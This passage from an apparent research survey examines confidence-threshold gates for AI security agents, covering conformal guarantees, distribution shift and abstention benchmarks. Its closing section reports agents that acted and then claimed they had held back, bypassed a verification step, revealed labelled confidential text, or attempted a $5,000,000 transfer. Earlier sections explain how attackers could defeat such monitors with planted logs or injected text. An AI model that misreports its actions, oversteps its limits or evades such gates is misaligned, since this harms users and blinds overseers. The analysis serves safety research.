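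Later work relaxes the requirement that losses be monotonic, but its guarantees are more limited. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) obtains guarantees for algorithms whose output is stable when the data change slightly. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) allows the risk to exceed the target by an amount of order √(log m / n), for m candidate thresholds and n calibration cases. With 100 thresholds and 1,000 cases, that amount is about 7 percentage points, ignoring constant factors, which is larger than many targets.

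Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, test a series of candidate thresholds. For each one, they count the errors among the calibration cases that pass and compute the highest true error rate still plausible given that count. They look for the loosest threshold at which this upper limit is below the target. Each test could pass a bad threshold by luck, so they divide the permitted probability of failure among the tests. The guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%, for the particular threshold the operator has. On CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, with a 1% target at that confidence, their classifier answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those answers wrong.

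The upper limit can be well above the observed rate. In the running example, 5 of the 545 actions that passed the middle threshold were hallucinated, or 0.9%. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is about 1.9%, and it is valid only if the operator fixed the threshold before looking at the data.

A common shortcut is to pick the threshold at which the error rate on past cases just meets the target. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested this on synthetic data with 200 calibration cases and a 5% target, and the error rate on new cases exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials. Methods that set a proper upper limit on the error rate never exceeded the target in those trials, but they often abstained on every case. With 200 cases and 90% confidence, the exact method can certify a 5% target only if at least 149 cases pass the threshold with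 no errors. Calibration does not make a weak score more informative, and on recordings of faulty machines, where the available scores barely separated good cases from bad ones, the certified methods abstained on nearly everything at targets up to 20%.

Other methods bound selective risk on average rather than with a chosen confidence. Bai and Jin do so for graded losses, and *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) first selects which cases to accept and then controls the risk among them. The older conformal risk control theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues bounds the expected loss over all cases, but the literature sometimes confuses it with a selective guarantee. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) credits Angelopoulos and colleagues with a high-confidence bound on selective risk, and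 a comparison table in *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) lists conformal risk control as selective.

| | Miss rate | Wrong-accept rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denominator | Hallucinated proposals | All proposals | Actions that run |
| Example of a method | Proposition 1 of Hammar and colleagues | Conformal risk control, as used by Feng and colleagues | The threshold search of Geifman and El-Yaniv |
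| Calibration data | Past hallucinated actions | Past proposals of every kind | Past proposals of every kind |
| Form of the guarantee | Average over calibration sets | Average over calibration sets | Chosen confidence for the set in hand |
| Fewest cases for a 5% limit | 19 hallucinated actions | 19 proposals | 59 passed actions with no errors, at 95% confidence and one preset threshold |
| If the agent hallucinates more often | Holds if hallucinations score as before | May fail | May fail |
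| A poor gate that still meets the limit | Passes a random 5% of all actions | Passes a few actions, mostly bad | Withholds everything |

These differences affect Hammar and colleagues' suggestion that advisory use can tolerate a higher miss rate. In automated response, total damage depends on the wrong-accept rate, because every bad action that passes the gate takes effect. In advisory use, the quality of what an analyst reads depends on selective risk. The miss rate alone determines neither quantity. With the looser threshold in the running example, the miss rate is 20% and one in 40 suggestions the analyst sees is bad. If half of the proposals were hallucinated and the gate behaved the same way, nearly one in five would be bad. An operator who relaxes the miss rate for advisory use therefore needs to know how often the agent hallucinates before judging whether an analyst can cope.

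### When new cases differ from the old ones

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases, and *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) warns that this may not hold in practice. The assumption is especially doubtful in security incidents, because an attacker could plant log entries that make all of the model's forecasts agree on the same wrong action. The resulting hallucination would score higher than almost any hallucination in the calibration set, and the 5% limit would offer no protection. Redesigning the network or updating the model can also shift the scores unintentionally.

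Rahman and colleagues state that when new cases differ from old ones, the risk is at most the original limit plus the total variation distance between the two distributions of cases. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. If it is 0.1, a 5% limit could become 15%. An operator rarely knows the distance, and an attacker benefits from making it large.

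Zhou and Wang measured the effect by splitting the same synthetic data two ways. When they mixed all groups at random between calibration and testing, two certified methods exceeded their limits in at most 1% of trials. When they tested on groups that were absent from calibration, the same methods exceeded their limits in 9% to 30% of trials, against a stated tolerance of 10%. In a test on AI-generated images, the outcome depended on which image generators were new. A certified threshold with a 20% target never failed when the new set included at most one of the three hardest-to-detect generators, and always failed when it included all three. An unfamiliar family of attacks could cause a security gate's threshold to fail in the same way.

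Attackers can cause such a shift on purpose. Rahman and colleagues calibrated a fixed threshold on injection attacks in which the attacker's text appeared word for word in what the agent read, then tested it on attacks in which the text did not appear verbatim. With a 2% budget, the average violation rate rose to 4.8%, and in the worst condition it reached 60%. Recalibrating their own method on the new attacks reduced the rate to 0.04%, but the score had become so uninformative that the gate blocked or altered 84% of harmless inputs. In eight other tests with new models or attacks, however, their method stayed within budget without recalibration, though no theorem guaranteed that it would.

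Weighting can help when the mix of cases has changed but each kind of case behaves as before. Feng and colleagues weight each calibration case by how common its app is in current use relative to the calibration data. For a security agent, if Linux servers made up 10% of past incidents and 40% of current ones, each past Linux incident would count four times. This assumes that the operator can estimate those shares and that a given score on a Linux server still means what it used to, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who changes what the score means.

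Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, weight past runs by their similarity to the current one and add a margin for the remaining difference. They have to assume that similar runs carry similar risk. In a test where conditions had changed, the measured rate of accepted failures was 0.3%, but the median margin was 0.675, or 67.5 percentage points, which rules out very little. They therefore present the margin as a warning that calibration data no longer fit, not as a guarantee.

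Khosravi and Huo drop the exchangeability assumption and recalibrate as outcomes arrive. Their main example is a hospital that updates its own language model every week. For each candidate threshold, the method places a running series of bets that the outputs passing it fail less often than the target rate. If the threshold is unsafe, the winnings are unlikely ever to grow large, however long the betting continues. The method uses the loosest threshold whose winnings have passed a fixed level. This bounds selective risk at every moment, with slack that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of released outputs and is still on the order of 10 percentage points after 100 outputs.

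These assumptions are hard to meet in security work. Risk must not change too quickly between recalibrations, looser thresholds must be riskier, and an automatic checker must evaluate every output, including those the gate withholds. A program can immediately check a drug dosage against a rule, but it may take days to learn whether isolating a server was necessary, and if the gate withheld the isolation, nobody may ever find out.

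### Rare actions inside a good average

A gate can meet an overall limit and still fail badly on one kind of action. Suppose needless server isolations make up 5% of an agent's hallucinations. A gate that stopped all the other hallucinations but none of these would have a miss rate of 5%.

Rahman and colleagues prove a corresponding result for the fields of a tool call, which carry very different risks. In a call that sends an email, outside text may legitimately shape the body but should not choose the recipient. If one kind of field makes up a share q of all fields, an overall budget α allows a violation rate as high as α/q in those fields. Fields that set the target of an action, such as a recipient or an account, made up about 12% of their data, so an overall budget of 1% could permit violations in about 8% of target fields. In one benchmark of injection attacks, a gate with a 10% overall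 budget had an overall violation rate of 2.9% but let through every attacked target field.

Their remedy is a separate threshold and budget for each kind of field. It assumes exchangeability within each kind and needs enough calibration cases for each, at least 99 for a 1% limit. Target fields had at least 145 cases for every model. Fields that held credentials never had more than 22, so Rahman and colleagues had to pool them with other high-risk fields, and a guarantee for the pool can hold even when one kind of field in it exceeds the limit. A security team would face the same shortage with its most destructive actions, since an agent may propose wiping a disk only a few times a year. Such actions need a fixed rule or human approval instead of a calibrated threshold.

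Salem and colleagues use a hierarchy of groups, in which a question that fails the threshold for its own small group can still pass the one for a broader group. They tested language models on multiple-choice questions and changed the mix of groups after calibration. A single threshold then exceeded its limit in up to 47% of trials. With the hierarchy, two of the three models had no violations in 500 trials on one benchmark, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower. Zhou and Wang instead applied the strictest group's threshold to every group, and with a 10% target, coverage fell from 62% to 2%.

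### Many steps in one incident

With an independent 2% risk at each step, the six-step ransomware plan had about an 11% chance of at least one hallucinated step. For a 12-step response, the chance is 1 − 0.98<sup>12</sup>, or 21.5%, and without independence it could be anywhere from 2% to 24%. An operator who wants a 2% limit for the whole response, whatever the dependence between steps, has to limit each step's risk to about 0.17%. That raises the minimum number of calibration cases from 49 to 599.

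Steps in the same incident usually depend on one another. An agent that wrongly concludes early that a server is infected may build every later step on that conclusion. So 12 steps from one past incident provide less evidence than single steps from 12 different incidents. Feng and colleagues split their calibration data into blocks of consecutive steps to reduce this problem. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that counting several related fields from one episode can make a guarantee look stronger than it is, and suggest using one field per episode.

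Opoku and Banahene avoid the problem by calibrating on whole runs. If S<sub>j</sub> is the risk score of step j, the score for a run is

1 − (1 − S<sub>1</sub>)(1 − S<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − S<sub>T</sub>),

which is high if any single step looks risky. The loss is 1 if the system accepts a run in which some step failed, and the threshold comes from the same formula as in conformal risk control. Steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, since exchangeability has to hold only between runs. In a simulation where the agent's tools became less reliable, calibrating only on the final answer led the system to accept failed runs at a rate of 10.4%, above the 8% target. A fixed threshold for whole runs reduced this to 1.3%, while the share of runs that the system stopped rose from 57% to 64%.

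However, each run supplies only one calibration case, and few teams have records of 99 comparable ransomware incidents. Timing is also a problem because a response agent may have isolated several servers by the end of a run, whereas a question-answering system can judge the whole run before it releases the answer. Opoku and Banahene therefore add an alarm that can stop a run partway through. Their theorem limits how often the alarm goes off when the system is working acceptably, but not how many bad runs the alarm misses, which matters more to an operator who relies on it to prevent damage.

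### Trying again until something passes

When the gate withholds an action, the system that Hammar and colleagues describe gathers feedback, for instance by testing the action on a replica of the network. It then prompts the model for new candidates and repeats this process until one passes. Proposition 1 covers only a single try. The analysis of repeated tries below is an inference from that proposition, which Hammar and colleagues do not prove for repeated tries.

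If the model produces three hallucinated actions in a row, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or 14%. After ten such tries it is 40%. Some tries will also produce sound actions, and Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula that covers both. If a fraction w of tries are hallucinated and pass, and a fraction g are sound and pass, then the probability that a hallucinated action is the one accepted within N tries is

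(w / (w + g)) × (1 − (1 − w − g)<sup>N</sup>).

In the earlier case, half of the proposals are hallucinated and only 10% of sound ones pass, so w is 2.5% and g is 5%. The probability of accepting a hallucinated action is 2.5% with one try, 18% with ten, and 33%, which is the selective risk, with no limit on tries. Once the loop is certain to accept something eventually, abstaining no longer reduces the number of bad actions, and the operator faces the selective risk at every stage of the response.

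Real tries are not independent. Iyengar reports that a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them, but the actual figure was 61% because the model almost never solved some of them. On another mathematics test, a third of the wrong answers were judged correct by at least six of eight language models. If an agent keeps proposing the same hallucination with the same low score, retrying adds little risk but makes no progress.

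Feedback can raise or lower the risk. If a replica shows that a patch had no effect, the next proposal should be better. But proposals made after feedback come from a different distribution than the first tries in the calibration set, so even the 5% limit for each try is no longer guaranteed. The model might, for instance, become more consistent in its forecasts about an action that is still wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) offers some related evidence from model-written programs checked by imperfect tests. It found that the rate of false passes rose with the number of attempts, and that once false passes were penalized, further attempts soon did more harm than good.

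An operator could calibrate the loop as a whole. For each past case, the agent would run through a fixed maximum number of tries, as if the gate had withheld every one, and the operator would record the highest score that any hallucinated try received. Applying Proposition 1 to those highest scores gives a threshold that, in at least 95% of new cases of this kind, no hallucinated try exceeds. The operator could not apply conformal risk control directly to the action that the loop finally accepts, because a stricter threshold can reject an early sound action and lead the loop to accept a later hallucinated one, which breaks the monotonicity the method needs. The threshold for the whole loop would be at least as high as the one for a single try, and after the last permitted try the agent would have to hand the incident to a person.

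## Experiments on the confidence scores that a threshold is applied to

Raising a threshold moves an operator along a risk-coverage curve, whereas a better confidence score lowers the curve. At the middle threshold in the running example, the gate stopped 95 of the 100 hallucinated actions but also withheld 360 sound ones. If a better score let the gate stop the same 95 while withholding only 100 sound actions, it would withhold 195 proposals instead of 455. At a cost of 100 per handover, the operator would save 26,000 on every 1,000 proposals without letting through any more hallucinated actions.

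Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give an exact formula for the two ways of lowering the curve. Let c be coverage, r<sub>0</sub> the error rate with no abstention, d the share of withheld answers that were wrong, and b the net number of answers that the method corrects, as a share of the answers it gives. Then

selective risk = r<sub>0</sub>/c − b − d(1 − c)/c.

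At a fixed coverage, only b and d can change. A better model raises b, and a better confidence score raises d. At the middle threshold, b is zero and d is 95/455, or 20.9%, which gives a selective risk of 0.9%. If a gate withheld the same number of actions at random, d would be 10% and the selective risk would stay at 10%.

### How each score is computed

Token probability is the confidence score that takes the least computation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compares two ways of combining these probabilities. One adds up their logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The other divides that sum by the number of tokens, so that long answers do not score lower just for being long. Averaging could be a poor choice for tool calls, which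 consist largely of fixed syntax. If a call has 20 tokens, and the model is certain of every token except the server's name, which has a probability of 50%, the product is 50% but the average corresponds to about 97% per token.

Stated confidence is a number that the model writes when prompted to rate how likely its answer is to be correct. It needs no access to the model's internals, so it works with any commercial model.

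To measure agreement, the operator asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and takes the share of samples that give the most common answer. Semantic entropy refines this for free text by grouping samples that mean the same thing and computing −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the samples. If ten samples split eight to two, agreement is 0.8 and entropy is about 0.5. If all ten match, agreement is 1 and entropy is 0, the values for maximum confidence.

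Self-verification shows the model its own answer and asks whether that answer is true or false. Phalod ignores the text of the reply and reads the model's raw scores for the two words, ℓ<sub>T</sub> and ℓ<sub>F</sub>. The confidence score is

e<sup>ℓ<sub>T</sub></sup> / (e<sup>ℓ<sub>T</sub></sup> + e<sup>ℓ<sub>F</sub></sup>).

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing its output. Training the probe requires past answers labelled right or wrong. Once trained, it adds little computation per answer, but it works only for models whose activations the operator can read.

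### Which scores lower the curve

Phalod tested five small open models on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which contains difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. With average token probability as the score, Qwen-7B could answer only 0.9% of ARC-Challenge while keeping its error rate at or below 10%. Self-verification raised that to 46.3%. Most of this gain reflects a weak baseline, because summed token probability reached 33.4% without the second prompt that self-verification needs. At a 20% error limit, summed probability did slightly better than self-verification, with 67.9% coverage against 66.6%.

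On TruthfulQA, self-verification lowered Qwen-7B's error rate at 80% coverage from 44.4% to 39.5%, but its coverage at 10% error stayed below 1%, compared with 11.8% for summed token probability. For TinyLlama, the smallest model, self-verification performed below chance. A randomly chosen correct answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one only 36% of the time, so a gate that used the score would have tended to pass wrong answers over correct ones. Phalod suggests that self-verification may detect weak reasoning more easily than fluent falsehoods, but acknowledges that the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to prove it.

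A checker stronger than the model it checks may help. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, had GPT-4.1 judge answers to academic multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. It approved 86% of its own wrong answers but only 38% of those from the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano. Part of the difference is probably because a weak model fails on easier questions, where errors are easier to spot.

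The wording of the prompt also affects confidence scores. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a study of a DeepSeek model and a Sonnet model, between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8 when the answers stayed the same and only the prompt for the confidence score changed. A threshold calibrated with one prompt may therefore not suit another.

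Zhang and colleagues compared confidence scores on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. When the gate withheld answers with the lowest token probability, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong. With semantic entropy, 85% were wrong, which matched TruthRL, a method that trains the model to abstain by rewarding correct answers and penalizing errors. TruthRL had a lower error rate, but only because its training had also improved the answers.

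They therefore trained the models purely for accuracy and left abstention to a threshold outside the model. With a probe as the score, this method's error rate at equal coverage was lower than TruthRL's in 17 of 27 comparisons, and 1.5 percentage points lower on average. The external threshold also lets the operator choose any coverage, whereas retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. However, about 26% of the answers given by the external-threshold method were still wrong. Accuracy training also weakened several scores for the Llama model, though a probe retrained on the updated model largely kept its quality. An operator who updates an agent should therefore expect to refit the score as well as the threshold.

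Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, searched ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters for the parts that drive the choice between answering and abstaining. They measured the difference between a model's raw scores for the most likely first word of an answer and the most likely first word of an abstention, such as "I don't know". They then scaled each part's output up or down to see whether this difference changed. It did for a median of 5.2% of the parts. Those that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

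A small classifier reading these parts made the right decision about whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, 12.2 percentage points more than the model's own preference. False abstentions, where the model declined a question it had enough information to answer, fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The same kind of classifier reading randomly chosen parts reached only about 69%, no better than the model's own preference. But HaMI, an existing detector that reads the activations more broadly, reached about 79%, so much of the benefit may come from reading activations at all. The experiment covers only questions that lack an answer or the information needed to find one. It does not test whether the classifier would catch a wrong answer to an ordinary question, which is closer to the problem of needlessly isolating a server.

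### What abstaining costs in correct answers

Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, measured how many correct answers a confidence gate withholds. Before answering, the model lists each piece of information the question requires and rates its confidence in each from 0 to 1. It answers only if the average reaches the threshold. Across 11 models and 817 TruthfulQA questions, a threshold of 0.9 reduced wrong answers from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions, and the models answered 87.6% of the questions.

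Each model abstained about 100 times on average. In 69% of those cases, the same model had answered correctly when forced to choose. The figures were similar for two variants of the method, at 64% and 66%. The score still identified errors better than chance, since the models would have got 31% of the withheld questions wrong, compared with 13% of all questions. By Chow's rule, abstaining on that group is worthwhile if an error costs more than about 3.2 times as much as an abstention. That condition is easily met when a wrong isolation costs 50,000 and a handover costs 100, but a person would still have to review about two correct answers for every error stopped.

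GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet were the newest commercial models in Şenol's test, although both developers have since released newer ones. When forced to answer, each got about 11% of the questions wrong. With the threshold at 0.9, each abstained on about 8%, and wrong answers fell to 8.7% of all questions, or 9.5% of the answers given. The far smaller Mistral 7B had almost identical results. The benchmark therefore does not seem to distinguish weak models from strong ones, perhaps because its questions are familiar from training data or some answers in its answer key are disputable.

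Five models, including GPT-5.5, were tested on 300 short-answer questions drawn from real web searches. When they had to answer every question, they got 41.2% wrong on average. With the threshold, they answered 83% of the questions and wrong answers fell to 27.4% of all questions, so about a third of the answers they gave were still wrong. The models again differed by only about a percentage point. None of these experiments tested the frontier models of late 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to those models' error rates.

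### Whether a prompt can serve as the threshold

Instead of building a gate, an operator could tell the model how serious errors are and let it decide when to abstain. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested this on ten models without retraining them. The prompt set the score at 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error. They varied the penalty λ from 0.1 to 100 and asked for a confidence score. Under this scoring, as under the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, the model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is about 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for 100.

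The models' abstention rates and stated confidence barely changed. They kept answering almost every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions that they mostly got wrong. When the penalty was 10 or more, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%, but its decisions to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Explicitly instructing the models to abstain when unsure made almost no difference.

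Wang and colleagues then applied the formula outside the model, using the model's stated confidence. This raised every model's score on Humanity's Last Exam at the higher penalties. GPT-5-mini's average score, divided by 1 + λ to make scores comparable across penalties, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. Software can therefore use a confidence score that the model itself hardly uses.

The external threshold still did not make the models safe to use. All ten averaged below zero on that test, so abstaining on every question would have been better. Their stated confidence was far too high. Gemini-3-Flash, for example, averaged 89%, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 points on average. This is a reason to calibrate the threshold on past outcomes instead of computing it from costs. Newer models may respond better to stated penalties, but an operator would need to test that before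 relying on a prompt. Hostile text in a tool's output could still override the prompt.

### Hand-set and calibrated cut-offs

A calibrated cut-off is not always better than a sensible guess. In *From Debate to Decision* by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), three models from different developers discussed multiple-choice questions over four rounds, and each gave a probability for every option. The system averaged these probabilities. Under its conformal rule, it kept every option whose average was above a calibrated level. It acted if only one option remained and otherwise passed the question to a person.

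By the final round, all three models agreed on a wrong answer to 586 of the 4,158 test questions and on the right answer to 3,434. The table shows how five rules handled these unanimous cases. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Rule | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Errors among answers let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every unanimous answer | 0% | 0% | 14.6% |
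| Top probability, cut-off set by hand at 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% | 4.6% |
| Top probability, cut-off tuned on past cases | 79.7% | 33.5% | 5.0% |
| Entropy, cut-off tuned on past cases | 80.0% | 35.1% | 5.0% |
| Conformal rule with a 95% target | 81.9% | 31.9% | 4.3% |

The hand-set cut-off performed about as well as the calibrated ones and flagged the fewest correct answers. The conformal rule's advantage is that it guarantees the options it keeps will include the correct one at least 95% of the time, on average, but this does not limit errors among the answers the system acts on. In mathematics, where the models were already right about 95% of the time, the rule flagged only 11% of the unanimous errors. In law, it flagged 98% of the unanimous errors, but also 96% of the correct answers.

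Whether a hand-set threshold works well depends partly on luck. In Şenol's experiment, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 reduced coverage by less than one percentage point, because nearly all the confidence scores were above 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore have caused almost no more abstentions than 0.5. An operator could have discovered this by testing the threshold on past cases with known outcomes, even without using them for a formal guarantee.

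Mouzouni's experiment shows that calibration can do little with an uninformative score. The system asks each question ten times and ranks the answers by how often they occur. It uses labelled cases to set how many of the top-ranked answers it must keep to include an acceptable one 90% of the time, and it raises a flag when the answer may lie outside the sample. For GPT-4.1, the procedure raised no flags on school mathematics or TruthfulQA. On the other three benchmarks, it flagged between 72% and 90% of the questions, including every question on which all ten samples agreed. The guarantee held, but the flags gave almost no help in deciding which answers to trust.

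### When the model is consistently wrong

Those flags appeared on unanimous answers because agreement measures whether a model repeats itself, and a model can repeat a mistake. In the migration scenario, all ten samples could recommend isolating the server, and more samples would add no information about the change calendar.

Mouzouni's published rates imply that all ten of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on 443 of 500 MMLU questions, and that the shared answer was wrong on about 71 of those, or 16%. The most common answer was wrong on 20% of all 500 questions, so even a gate that passed only unanimous answers would have removed little risk, letting through about 70% of the errors. A gate calibrated to let through at most 5% of errors would have to withhold every answer, because far more than 5% of the errors have the highest possible score. Drawing 20 samples instead of one lowered the error rate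 only from 21.2% to 20.0%. For 15% of the questions, none of the 20 samples was right.

Other measurements gave similar results. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) repeated its tests with different people running them. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 28% of the cases were confidently wrong in every replication and 50% in at least one. Some of that agreement may come from a bias toward a particular answer letter. When the options were reordered, GPT-4.1's most common choice had the same content in only 56% of cases. A few questions also seem to have ambiguous or incorrect answer keys. In the smaller study of the DeepSeek and Sonnet models on trivia questions, all three extra samples repeated the original wrong answer in 4 of DeepSeek's 9 errors and 2 of Sonnet's 8.

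Using several different models reduces the problem less than one might hope. In the debate experiment, the three models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and on 24% of those they converged on the same wrong answer after discussion. This removed the disagreement that would have warned an operator. The hand-set cut-off on the models' stated probabilities still caught about four in five unanimous errors. It may therefore be better to combine agreement with another score, and to record each model's answer before it is shown the others'.

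### From answers to actions

Nearly all of this evidence concerns answers, most of them to questions with a fixed correct answer. Scores that rank answers well may rank actions badly, because an action's outcome depends on the state of a system that may change while the agent works, and a single wrong detail can make an otherwise plausible tool call harmful. None of these experiments tests a score on proposed security actions.

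*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compares the sequences of actions that agents take when they attempt the same task repeatedly. Across four models, agents whose action sequences varied less were more often correct, but on the 36 hardest tasks this relationship reversed for three of the four models. Of 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently on a hard task, automatic marking counted 52 as wrong, and roughly 70% of those were real errors on closer inspection. The high error rate is partly due to how hard tasks were defined, as those on which the models averaged below 40%. The reversal is harder to explain that way, and it suggests that consistent behaviour is least trustworthy on the tasks where an operator most needs a warning. The same risk applies to the score that Hammar and colleagues derive from agreement among a model's forecasts.

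## Benchmarks of agents left to decide for themselves when to stop

An operator without a gate relies on the agent to stop when it should. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well agents do this. *AgentAbstain* (Liu et al., 2026) uses everyday digital tasks such as booking travel, handling email and managing files. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) simulates security incidents in which the agent can isolate machines during an attack. In both, the model's tool calls run without an outside check, so the results reflect the model's own judgement.

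### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

AgentAbstain consists of 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and abstain from the other, and the two differ in a single detail of the request, the data or the tools. In the first version of one pair, the agent has to write a short text file and copy it into an archive folder. The second version also tells it to permanently delete everything in the surrounding folder, including the archive. In another pair, the request is the same in both versions, but in one of them a location log gives conflicting places for the same time.

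There are eight kinds of reason to abstain. An agent could spot five before it uses any tool: a missing detail, an ambiguous instruction, contradictory requirements, a high-stakes action that nobody has justified, and the lack of a necessary tool. It can discover the other three only as it works, because a tool may fail, evidence may conflict, or a new risk may appear, such as a "do not delete" label on a file.

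The tasks run in 42 sandboxes, which are simulated systems with working tools. GPT-5.4 wrote the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them. Three outside annotators later reviewed 40 of the pairs, and each rated at least 92.5% of them well designed.

Each pair has one task the agent should complete and one it should decline, and the agent passes only if it gets both right. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets one task in every pair wrong, so it scores zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability x passes a pair with probability x(1 − x), which is never more than 25%. An agent that did nothing would get full marks on a benchmark made up only of tasks to decline.

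Liu and colleagues check both the agent's actions and its final message. A program searches the log of tool calls for the commit calls that would carry out the request. GPT-5.4 then reads only the final message and judges whether the agent declined, asked a question or flagged the problem. If the task would change a system, the agent has to pass both checks. If the task only calls for a report, only GPT-5.4's judgment counts, because the message is all the agent delivers. In one validation round, GPT-5.4 disagreed with the majority of human annotators on 4 of 200 responses.

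### Acting well and stopping well

Of the 17 models that Liu and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%, a statistical tie, and GPT-4o came last with 33.0%. On average, the models got 80.6% of tasks right when they should act and 59.1% when they should abstain. If success on one task in a pair were independent of success on the other, the models would pass about 48% of pairs on average. They actually passed 45.7%, so an agent's ability to do a task barely predicts whether it will notice a reason not to do it.

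Liu and colleagues conclude that better task-solving alone will not close the gap. Their own further analysis makes this less certain. It separates how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of task from how readily it abstains, much as earlier sections separated the quality of a score from the position of the threshold. Let H be the share of should-abstain tasks on which a model abstains, and F the share of should-act tasks on which it abstains needlessly. The measure of how well it tells them apart is

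d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The value ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came next, so the models that distinguished the tasks best were also among the most capable.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had nearly the same d′ (1.78 and 1.73), but GPT-5.5 got 87% of should-act tasks and 61% of should-abstain tasks right, while Opus 4.7 got 77% and 79%. Most of that difference comes from how readily each model stops, which an operator might be able to adjust. DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro also had similar d′ to each other, but V4 Pro, the newer model, leaned further toward acting. On pairs with a high-stakes action, V3.2 scored 29.4% and V4 Pro scored 6.7%.

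These values also give a rough idea of how often a model with a strict threshold would abstain on tasks it should complete. Suppose Gemini 3.1 Pro could miss no more than 5% of the cases in which it should abstain, the bound that Hammar and colleagues chose for their gate. If the normal distributions assumed in computing d′ still fit at that level, it would also abstain on about 34% of the tasks it should complete, and GPT-4o would abstain on about 74%.

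The models also showed no more restraint when an action would change a system. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that involved such a change and 61.8% of those that only called for a report, and seven of the 17 refused less often when the task involved a change. Under Chow's rule, an agent should abstain more readily when a mistake would do more harm. This comparison tests that imperfectly, because a wrong report on medical records could do more harm than a badly drafted email. Still, it suggests that models do not treat a change to the system as a reason for caution in itself.

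The kind of problem affected results more than when the problem appeared. Models passed an average of 67% of pairs when the necessary tool was missing but 28% when evidence conflicted, and the best model passed 40% of those. Conflicting evidence is common in security work. In the migration scenario, the file names suggest ransomware while the calendar of approved changes suggests routine maintenance, so even an agent that looked up the calendar might still isolate the server.

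The tool logs support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues examined cases in which the agent could discover the problem only while working. In 74% of the failures, a warning sign had already appeared in a tool's output and the agent went ahead. In another 23% the sign never appeared, and in 3% the agent acted before it could have seen it. They describe the first group as failures of compliance rather than awareness, although a warning in the output doesn't prove that the model registered it. Either way, more lookups would not have prevented most of these failures. A gate that checked tool outputs for the warning could have prevented some of them.

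### How agents fail to abstain

Combining the two checks gives four possible outcomes when an agent should abstain. The table shows how often each occurred across all 17 models.

| Outcome | What the agent did | What its final message said | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful abstention | Withheld the action | Declined, asked or flagged the problem | 59.9% |
| Implicit abstention | Withheld the action | Nothing about a problem | 17.8% |
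| No abstention | Went ahead | Nothing about a problem | 19.7% |
| Post-hoc abstention | Went ahead | Claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

Post-hoc abstention is the rarest of the four and the most misleading. In the earlier cancelled-flight case, the conditions for the new booking contradicted each other, which a careful agent could have noticed before calling any tool. Seven models cancelled the flight before raising the contradiction. An operator who read only their messages would think they had held back. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 abstained only after acting in 10.1% and 8.6%, respectively, of the tasks where they should not have changed a system.

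Some models recognised a problem and worked around it. Opus 4.7 used a different tool to bypass a required verification step, and GPT-5.4 read out a confidentiality label before producing the protected text. Three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 in a task where they should have stopped, and only the low balance in the simulated account blocked the payment.

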